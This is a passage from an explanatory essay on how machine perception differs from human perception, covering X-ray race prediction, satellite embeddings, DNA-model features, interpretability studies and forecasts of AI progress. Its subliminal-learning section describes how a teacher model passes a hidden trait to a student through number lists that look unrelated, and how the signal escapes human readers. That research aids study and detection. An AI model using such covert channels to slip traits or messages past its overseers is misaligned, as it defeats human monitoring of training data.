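| Diagnoses | 0.57–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray with the brightest areas, mainly bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
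| Complete chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |

The AUC did fall, to 0.75, when the researchers controlled for disease by training a network on data with diseases equally distributed between groups, so disease may contribute more than the table suggests.

The signal was also hard to remove from the image. Networks were usually almost as accurate with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. For some networks, a filter removed the broad areas of light and dark, leaving only the fine detail. These networks still performed well on images so degraded that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. The researchers found no particular feature or region that explained the result.

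Later studies found some of the cues. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the signal lies in the brightness of the pixels rather than in anatomy. They found that a count of how many pixels have each shade of grey was enough to predict race, even though it discards the structure of the picture. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) points to the way hospitals take and process the images, including the patient's position relative to the X-ray machine. Part of what the networks detect may therefore come from the circumstances of the scan rather than the patient's body. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Gichoya's networks still worked when the researchers trained them on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment.

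A network that can learn to recognise race does not necessarily use race when it looks for disease. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained a network to diagnose chest diseases, froze its weights, and then tried to predict race from its internal numbers. The AUC was only 0.64, and 0.62 on images from elsewhere. Cropping the images to the lungs reduced the AUC on the outside images to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, found larger racial differences in the representation of a model trained to serve many purposes than in that of a network trained on a single disease. The features a machine picks out of an X-ray therefore depend heavily on its training, as they did in the experiments on shape and texture.

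The comparison with doctors is also uneven. The networks learned from tens of thousands of labelled examples, whereas radiologists never get feedback on a patient's race. The retinal experiment shows that people can quickly pick up some of a hidden signal once somebody points it out. The X-rays reduced to fine detail are stronger evidence of a limit on human vision, because trained specialists could not even tell what kind of picture they were looking at.

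### Satellite data as lists of numbers

People cannot learn to see radar. AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google DeepMind model from 2025, combines radar with visible and infrared satellite images, laser measurements of height and other data. Radar works at night and through cloud, and infrared light shows differences between plants that look equally green to people.

*AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and Pasquarella, 2025) introduced a model that summarises each ten-metre square of land, for each year, as a list of 64 numbers, and released the lists for 2017 to 2024. None of the 64 numbers has a name such as "wetness" or "tree cover". As in an image network's representation, the meaning comes from which squares have similar lists.

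People recover information from the lists by supplying examples. Suppose the lists had only three numbers, and someone had visited a maize field at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a wheat field at (0, 0.6, 0.8). An unvisited field at (0.6, 0.8, 0) has a dot product of 0.96 with the maize and 0.48 with the wheat, so it is probably maize. With more examples, a simple program can map the crops of a whole region. Brown and colleagues compared the lists with other ways of summarising satellite data on a varied set of mapping tasks, and only the lists consistently did better than the rest.

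This procedure can map only categories that people already recognise. A map of maize, for example, requires somebody who can identify maize on the ground. If the 64 numbers also separate two kinds of land that people have never distinguished, no map will show the difference until somebody looks for unexplained clusters in the numbers and visits those places.

### DNA and the features of Evo 2

People can read DNA as a string of the letters A, C, G and T, but they cannot tell from the letters what most stretches do. Evo 2, a model the Arc Institute released in 2025, learned from trillions of these letters by predicting the next one. To predict well, it has to pick up patterns such as those that mark where genes begin and end.

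In the version with seven billion weights, each letter produces a list of 4,096 numbers at one of the later layers. A single number in the list tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a much longer one in which nearly every number is zero. In a common version, training minimises

error = Σ (original number − reconstructed number)² + λ × Σ |feature|

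The first sum makes sure the longer list still contains enough information to rebuild the original. The second penalises every active feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ideally, each feature then responds to one recognisable thing.

To find out what a feature responds to, researchers compare it with what biologists already know about the same sequences. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) did this with a DNA model much smaller than Evo 2. Some features responded to a single letter, and others to known sites where proteins attach to DNA and switch genes on or off. In Evo 2, researchers have found features that mark prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's.

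Such matches are easy to overrate. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) converted Evo 2's 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features and looked for those that were more active in DNA relevant to biosecurity. If each feature had a 1% chance of seeming relevant by accident, more than 300 would seem relevant. The researchers used the same data to choose the features and to display them, so they describe the results only as candidate associations. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library with a similar procedure, also describes it as a first step, not a validated discovery tool.

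Features that match nothing in the biologists' records are the most interesting for the question of how differently machines perceive the world, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Such a feature might correspond to a real biological category that nobody has discovered, or it might be an accident of training, and only laboratory experiments could determine which. The named features therefore show that Evo 2 and biologists have some categories in common, but not how many categories Evo 2 has that biologists lack.

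### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a hidden instruction to love a certain animal, such as the owl. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and a filter discarded any reply that contained anything else. The researchers trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answered "owl" more often than before, although it had never received the instruction.

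The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3-VL, a model that takes in text and images. When asked about an animal it loves, the model named a cat in 8% of its answers before training and 42% after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored cats.

#### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud's team found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights. One explanation is that a model uses the same weights for many unrelated purposes. For example, a weight in the base model might affect how often it produces both "owl" and 087. An instruction to love owls would then also make 087 more common in the teacher's lists. A student learning to copy the lists would have to produce 087 more often, and the easiest way may be to raise the same weight, which would also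 make "owl" more likely. In a model with different weights, 087 might have no connection with owls.

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument, which is simplest for a teacher that acquired its trait through training. Let Δ be the list of weight changes that turned the base model into the teacher, and g the list of how strongly each weight affects the score for some number. The teacher's score for that number differs from the base model's by about g·Δ, the dot product of the two lists. If a student starts from the base model and takes one small step towards copying the teacher's score, then

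student's change = η(g·Δ)g

where η is the size of the step. The dot product of this change with Δ is η(g·Δ)², which cannot be negative. Copying the teacher's numbers therefore never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer, whatever the numbers are about. The argument assumes small changes and identical starting weights.

More recent results show that a shared base model helps greatly but is not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared students with controls whose teacher had no special preference. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any control did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, only 19% did, typically by less than one point.

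#### How robust the effect is

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adding a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaving its original weights fixed. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the conversation began with the same standard instruction as in training, but in only 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues have since produced subliminal learning without LoRA in a small model, so LoRA cannot be the whole cause. Still, the effect seems too fragile to occur every time one model learns from another.

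Part of the hidden signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only the same overall frequencies. These lists transferred 40% to 92% of the preference in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. A person reading the lists would notice nothing, but a program that counts the numbers could find this part of the signal.

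#### Numbers that change how a model represents images

Subliminal learning mostly concerns what models say, but Amjith and colleagues also found an effect on how they represent pictures. They compared each student's representation of 160 unrelated images with the base model's, and measured

shift = movement towards images of the trait / distance from other images to images of the trait

A shift of 100% would mean that a photograph of a cloud had moved as far towards the cats as cats are from other animals. The average shift for animals and colours was 5.4%, and 53 of the 56 students moved in the expected direction. A model trained only on numbers therefore came to treat unrelated pictures as slightly more like cats.

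The shift was about as large whether the teacher model's preference was strongly for or against the trait, so the student model seems to pick up the topic but not the attitude. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students also sometimes develop preferences for traits that are similar, but not identical, to the teacher's.

A 5% shift barely changes how a model perceives the world. But it arises from data that people would consider irrelevant to vision, so they would have no reason to check for it. Amjith and colleagues found a way to detect it by translating the changes in a student's weights into the words those changes made more likely. This revealed the trait of nearly every student. Like making metamers, the method requires access to the model's weights.

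### Whether these machines are just instruments

People have used instruments to extend their senses for centuries. A microscope turns something invisible into a picture that people can examine, and people don't think it has its own way of perceiving the world. By this reasoning, a network that finds hidden signs in X-rays is a more powerful instrument of the same kind, and it is little evidence that machines will come to perceive the world very differently from people.

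Amershi and colleagues recommend designing AI systems this way, so that they communicate through signals both people and machines can perceive. A system that finds a tumour can highlight the suspicious area on the slide, whatever cues it used. A car that detects an object by laser can draw it on a screen for the driver. Differences in perception can also be useful, because people and machines tend to make different mistakes. Amershi and colleagues cite a breast cancer study in which combining human and machine answers could have cut the human error rate by up to 85%, if it had always been clear whose answer to follow.

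The comparison to a microscope fits an infrared camera well but a neural network less well. A person looks at the specimen through a microscope and decides what it is, whereas a neural network usually classifies the input itself and outputs a conclusion. The person can inspect that conclusion without learning what it was based on.

Maps that highlight important regions of an image show where a network found something but not what it found. In retinal images, the maps highlighted the optic disc and blood vessels, and Delavari's team needed three more rounds of work to turn that into five differences people could look for. The maps were even less useful for the X-rays. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions that the maps marked as important, the networks could still predict race with an AUC of at least 0.67.

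Translation also depends on people having suitable words. *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery* describes a network that sorted scans of diseased retinas into groups without any medical labels. Two teams of specialists then looked at ten scans from each group and suggested, in clinical terms, up to three features the scans shared. This method can uncover new subtypes of a disease, but only if the specialists can see and name what the scans have in common.

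Sometimes no single picture suits both people and machines. Hart's *How AIs See Our World* describes a 2025 study of photographs taken in low light. Photo software normally removes the random speckle from such pictures to make them look better. The researchers kept it because it contained information that helped a network work out how the people in the photographs were standing. The network did much better, but the pictures had purple blotches that made them unattractive to people.

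Even a good translation may come too late. A doctor has time to check a highlighted scan, but a driver may have only a moment to decide whether the car has detected something real. Translation can also hide changes in the signals a system relies on. Amershi and colleagues suggest that when engineers retrain a system, it may come to rely more or less on radar or inaudible sound, as long as it still seems consistent to its users.

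Philosophers disagree about how much of this matters for science. Inkeri Koskinen argues that existing accounts of how scientists rely on one another do not cover AI, because they require trust between scientific agents. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that scientists can trust AI-based results without full transparency. Peters may well be right, since police officers trust a sniffer dog without knowing what it smells. But the dog perceives the world very differently from the officers. The instrument objection shows that people can often use what a machine detects, but not that the machine perceives as they do.

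### What general-purpose models take in

The leading general-purpose models take in text and images, and some also take in sound and video, all formats that people created for their own eyes and ears. Data from beyond the human senses is usually converted into one of these formats first. A radar scan, for example, is turned into a coloured picture, or a specialist program analyses it and outputs the result as text. DNA is a partial exception because it is already a string of letters, but a model trained mainly on human writing will not find the patterns in it that Evo 2 does.

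For now, mainly specialist machines use the inputs most unfamiliar to people. Such machines are already common, at least in medicine. By May 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 medical devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. Most of these devices work on images that doctors also look at.

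The division could break down if developers train general-purpose models directly on other kinds of data, as the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt has predicted. Training on radar or DNA might also change how a model represents ordinary photographs, though nobody has shown this. Qwen3-VL processes words and pictures with the same weights, which is why training on numbers could alter its representation of images.

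General-purpose models do not need new sensors to detect what people miss. A retinal photograph or an X-ray is an ordinary image file, and any model that accepts images receives the same pixels as the specialist networks. Whether it uses the hidden signals depends on whether its training rewards them, just as training on small invisible patterns produced adversarial examples. Subliminal learning already occurs in general-purpose language models, and Tang and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models on the outputs of other models. Machines may therefore diverge from people soonest in how they read text and pictures that people can also see.

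## Forecasts of when machine perception will become alien

Few people have forecast when machines will come to perceive the world in alien ways, and most who have tie the change to a level of machine ability instead of a date. They write mainly about concepts or abstractions, the categories a machine uses internally, so their forecasts are more about how machines will group things than about what machines will detect.

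### A peak near human ability

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described the views of Olah, who then led an OpenAI team that studied what neural networks compute internally. Hubinger stresses that the post is his own interpretation, but Olah commented that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views at the time.

Hubinger's post includes a curve that Olah liked to use, showing how easy models are to understand as they become stronger. It starts high because people can read the simplest models directly, such as a formula that predicts house prices by adding a fixed sum for each square metre. The curve then falls because somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused versions of them. It rises again as models improve and their concepts become clearer. Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1,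 a strong image classifier of its time, was easier to understand than the weaker AlexNet. He expected the rise to continue until about human-level performance. After that, he expected models' concepts to stay clear but become increasingly alien, so the curve would fall for good. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, described earlier, predicts much the same sequence.

A reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program far better at Go than any person, would sit on the curve. Olah said he could only speculate, but thought it must have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped people could still understand them with effort. Even ordinary image classifiers use features that are new to people at first, he said, and he had learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart. He pictured the curve's final descent as gradual, with abstractions that are very useful to anyone who masters them but take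 more and more work to learn. The experiment in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero fits this picture, although the researchers had first discarded the concepts that were hardest to teach.

Hubinger suspects that the curve falls at the end only because it is for an unaided human judge. If other AI systems helped the judge, understanding might keep improving or level off. That would make a machine's concepts easier to use, but the machine would still perceive the world differently from an unaided person.

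Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, doubted the evidence for the rising part of the curve. Stronger classifiers seemed to have more humanlike concepts, but researchers did not know in detail how the networks built them. When researchers generated images to maximally activate a single neuron, the results could be unrecognizable. Filan also pointed out that a model that is hard to understand is not necessarily alien, because it may use familiar concepts that are hard to find inside it. People understand their own concepts easily, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring of the brain.

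### Ten times human intelligence

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had reached a similar view before Hubinger's post appeared. In issue 80 of the Alignment Newsletter, he summarised a 2019 interview in which he guessed that AI systems would become easier to understand as they began to use human concepts. He expected sufficiently intelligent systems to "probably find even better concepts that are alien to us", but systems, say, ten times more intelligent than people would probably still use concepts that people could understand.

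Shah gave no date for alien concepts, but he gave a very rough 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broadly human-level abilities, within 20 years, or by about 2039. Alien concepts would come some time after that. He said this part of his argument was quite weak if AI advanced in a sudden leap, because machines might then pass quickly through the range in which people could understand them.

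In the comments, Donald Hobson objected that Shah was treating concepts as points on a single line from worse to better, with human concepts partway along. He argued that if there are many ways to divide up the world, a machine about as capable as a person could use categories that predict equally well but look nothing like human ones. Another commenter replied that the world determines many categories, and that even aliens would notice trees because they are a recurring pattern. Shah agreed with this reply, which is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

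Richard Ngo accepted the point about trees but not about betrayal, a category that depends on how human minds work. He thought machines would probably share people's simpler categories but would be less likely to share the more abstract ones. Shah answered that early AI systems would have to deal with people, so they would need a concept of betrayal too.

Hobson also pointed to image classifiers, which performed about as well as people on ImageNet but did not make very similar mistakes. Shah replied that these networks were far worse than people at other visual tasks. They had humanlike detectors for edges, curves and colours, but their higher-level concepts were strange. He thought those concepts were simply bad and worked only because ImageNet was a narrow test.

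Hobson suggested a way to settle this. If networks' concepts are an early stage on the way to human ones, small children should have similar concepts. If networks are better than children in some respects and worse in others, there is probably more than one route to human ability. Current evidence leans towards Hobson on this point. An ImageNet classifier can name dog breeds that few three-year-olds know, but many such networks fail on broken outlines, while three-year-olds' perception is already very robust. Shah's explanation also has some support, because networks trained less narrowly, on several views of a scene, came much closer to people at judging three-dimensional shape.

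Hobson also expected people to have fewer blind spots about things that mattered to their ancestors, such as trees, than about other things. Alien concepts should then appear earlier in fields like genetics than in the recognition of everyday objects. He added that a system could be hard to understand even if only a third of its concepts were beyond the human level. If so, there may be no single moment when machines become alien.

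### Whether more capable vision models are harder to understand

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, May 2026) allows a partial test of Olah's curve. The study compared how well people could understand the features of six vision transformers. Two of them, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from labelled photographs. The other four were foundation models: CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3.

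The researchers used sparse autoencoders, described earlier, to separate each model's internal numbers into features. For each of 559 photographs, they took the three features that mattered most to each model's answer. For each feature, participants saw nine pictures that activated it strongly, maps of where it was active in those pictures, and an artificial image designed to activate it as much as possible. Some participants then clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new picture, while others described the feature in words. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

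Clicks are hard to compare between features, because some features respond to a tiny spot and others to half the picture. The researchers therefore adjusted the scores. Let p be the share of the picture where the feature is less active than at the click, and m the share where it is less active than its average for that picture. Then

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m) if p is at least m

score = 0.5 × p / m if p is below m

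A click at a point of average activity always scores 0.5, the chance level. A click where the feature is more active than in 90% of the picture scores 0.75 if the feature is concentrated in a small area (m = 0.8) and 0.9 if it is spread out (m = 0.5).

| Model | Training | Click score (chance = 50) | Agreement between people's descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
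| CLIP | Pictures with text | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with text | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |

All four foundation models were harder to understand than ViT-B, a model of about the same size. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may do so well partly because they have developed "superhuman" features, which help with the task but make little sense to people.

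Whether this fits Olah's curve depends on what counts as human-level performance. The best networks have matched people on ImageNet for years, so these models could be past the peak, where the curve predicts the fall that the researchers found. But none of the six comes close to a person's general ability. If the curve measures that, they should still be on the rising part, and the foundation models should have been easier to understand than ViT-B. The closest comparison in the study, between the small and large models trained on labels, does suggest a rise. The larger model did better on clicks and agreement, and about equally well on how closely people's descriptions matched the pictures.

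The researchers found no significant relationship between how easy a model was to understand and how well it performed on any of three visual tasks, and they conclude that the two are largely independent. But with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be significant. Ease of understanding had correlations of between −0.48 and −0.60 with ImageNet accuracy, and between −0.54 and −0.77 with the ability to divide a scene into labelled regions. These results are compatible with no relationship, but also with a fairly strong tendency for better models to be harder to understand.

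A feature can also be hard to understand without being alien. Models were much easier for people to understand when their features responded to small, well-defined areas (rank correlation of 0.91 for clicks). A feature that responds to a whole street scene may represent something as ordinary as "busy", but people have nothing definite to point to. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, was one of the most capable models and still did much better on clicks than DINOv2. This suggests that changing the training method can recover at least some of the lost clarity.

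Models that grouped objects into broad categories more as people do also had more understandable features. Using the same parts of a picture as people made no clear difference, so a model can use those parts and still represent them in a way that people cannot follow.

People also judged their own understanding poorly. They felt most confident about DINOv2's features, which scored lowest on clicks and agreement. This is a reason to be cautious about informal impressions that one model's concepts are clearer than another's, including the comparison of InceptionV1 with AlexNet.

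### A forecast for 2030

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt used trends in data, computation and test results to forecast what a large general-purpose model would be like in 2030. He thought developers would train it on more than text and images, possibly including molecular structures, network traffic, low-level computer code, astronomical images and brain scans. The model might then develop a strong intuitive grasp of subjects that people have little experience of, and form concepts that people do not have.

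Steinhardt expected models to be trained on additional kinds of data, but said only that these might include the most unfamiliar kinds and might lead to new concepts. He also expected models' abilities to be uneven, so a model could understand stars and genes much better than people do and still struggle with basic physical tasks. In his forecast, unlike Olah's and Shah's, the unfamiliar concepts would come from unfamiliar data and would not require a machine that surpasses people in general.

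Steinhardt gave two reasons why developers would use such data. Combining language with other data, such as proteins, is commercially useful because users can then ask in words for explanations and changes. Developers were also running out of text, while other sources of data were growing fast. He expected astronomy to soon produce exabytes of data a day (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and put genetics at about a tenth of an exabyte a day.

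By the end of 2026, only part of the forecast has come true. Some leading general-purpose models now take in sound and video, but specialist systems still handle most of the data that is strangest to people. For Steinhardt to be right, a single model would have to combine such data with language by 2030. Engineers already know how to train models on each kind of data separately, so the outcome depends heavily on whether developers think combining them is worth the cost.

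The commercial reason could also make such a model less alien. Training a model on proteins together with written explanations of them somewhat favours organising proteins in ways that people can describe, whereas training on raw telescope data alone provides no such pressure. It would also be hard to tell whether the model had formed concepts people lack, as it already is with the DNA model Evo 2.

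No survey or forecast from 2025 or 2026 appears to estimate when machine perception will become alien. Recent forecasters mostly ask when AI will automate research or outperform people at most tasks. Kohitij Kar's prediction of a widening gap between networks and primate brains, mentioned earlier, has no date either.

### How much depends on the definition

The forecasters are partly predicting different things.

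| Forecaster | What would be alien | What would bring it about | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah, as Hubinger describes him | Abstractions that take people more and more effort to understand | Performance beyond about the human level | None |
| Shah | Concepts people cannot understand | Intelligence well over ten times human | None, but after AGI |
| Steinhardt | Concepts people do not have | Training on unfamiliar kinds of data | Possibly by 2030 |
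| Kar | Features that primate brains lack | Current training methods, if nobody corrects them | Already present and growing |

The four forecasters could agree on every measurement of the networks that predict race from X-rays and still disagree about whether their perception is alien. The networks detect something that radiologists miss, so they already differ from people in what they detect. But race is a human category, so they do not meet Steinhardt's description. Researchers have needed years to explain part of the signal, which puts the networks somewhere on Olah's downward slope. But some of the explanation is simply how many pixels have each shade of grey, so Shah could reasonably say that people can understand it.

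The size of the difference between human and machine perception matters as much as the kind. People can learn to use part of the signal that separates men's retinas from women's, but the best network still does far better. That signal is alien if the term covers any signal people can't use as well as the machine, but not if it covers only signals people can learn nothing about.

Much of the dispute between those who think machine perception is already alien and those who expect it later is therefore about what "alien" means. Both groups disagree more substantially with people who expect lasting convergence, who predict different results from the same experiments. Forecasters could avoid the dispute over meaning by naming a test and a score. For example, they could estimate the first year in which the leading general-purpose models match fewer than half of people's odd-one-out choices on new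 pictures, without training for the task.

### From levels of ability to dates

Anyone who expects machines to form alien concepts at a certain level of ability also needs to estimate how soon they will reach it. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

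The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. Outsiders cannot fully check this attribution because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

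If a level of ability is D years away at the old pace, and progress is now r times as fast, then

years remaining = D / r

The pace could also keep rising. If it grows at a continuous rate k, then

years remaining = ln(1 + kD/r) / k

A pace that doubles every two years, for instance, has a k of about 0.35. The table applies these formulas to three possible distances.

| Pace compared with the old one | 5 years away | 10 years away | 20 years away |
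|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 4.5 years | 9.1 years | 18.2 years |
| 1.4 times | 3.6 years | 7.1 years | 14.3 years |
| 1.9 times | 2.6 years | 5.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 2.9 times | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.9 times, doubling every two years | 1.9 years | 3.0 years | 4.4 years |

Faster progress also brings forecasts closer together when people disagree about how far beyond the human level machines must be before their concepts become alien. Suppose one person thinks this happens at a level that would take 5 years to reach at the old pace, and another at a level that would take 20. Their dates differ by 15 years at the old pace, about 8 years at 1.9 times that pace, and only about two and a half years if the pace also keeps doubling.

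Some readers of METR's report expect the acceleration to compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve through better methods as well as larger amounts of computation, so if computation grows at its usual rate, better methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding those methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

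rate of new methods = √(labour × computation for experiments)

so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to produce new methods two to three times as fast. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times, because the easiest discoveries come first and later ones take more work. If better models then speed up research further, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, meaning by late 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion about AI systems that improve themselves, but adds that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could run into bottlenecks.

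If anything like this happens, Shah's forecast becomes less reassuring. He expected a period in which machines surpassed people but still used concepts people could understand. A range of ability that would have taken ten years to cross at the old pace would take about five at 1.9 times that pace, or three if the pace kept doubling. People would have less time to learn the concepts in that range, and on Olah's account each one takes more effort than the last. Hubinger's suggestion that AI could help people understand other AI would become more important, because that help could speed up too.

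These conversions depend on a weak link between METR's estimate and perception. The index measures how well models do on tasks with clear answers, and nobody has shown how many points on it "ten times more intelligent" would correspond to. A model could also improve quickly at programming without any change in how it groups photographs. Models have already passed some proposed thresholds, such as the 70% ImageNet accuracy beyond which Linsley and colleagues found a worse match with the brain, so faster progress cannot change when those thresholds are reached.

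Faster AI research would probably affect Steinhardt's forecast less than the others. AI assistants could help researchers design a model for radar or brain scans sooner, but the researchers would still need scanners, satellites and patients to supply the data. Whether the leading general-purpose models learn from such data also depends on what customers will pay for. A company could build a machine that is far better than people at mathematics and programming and still train it almost entirely on text, pictures and sound made for people.
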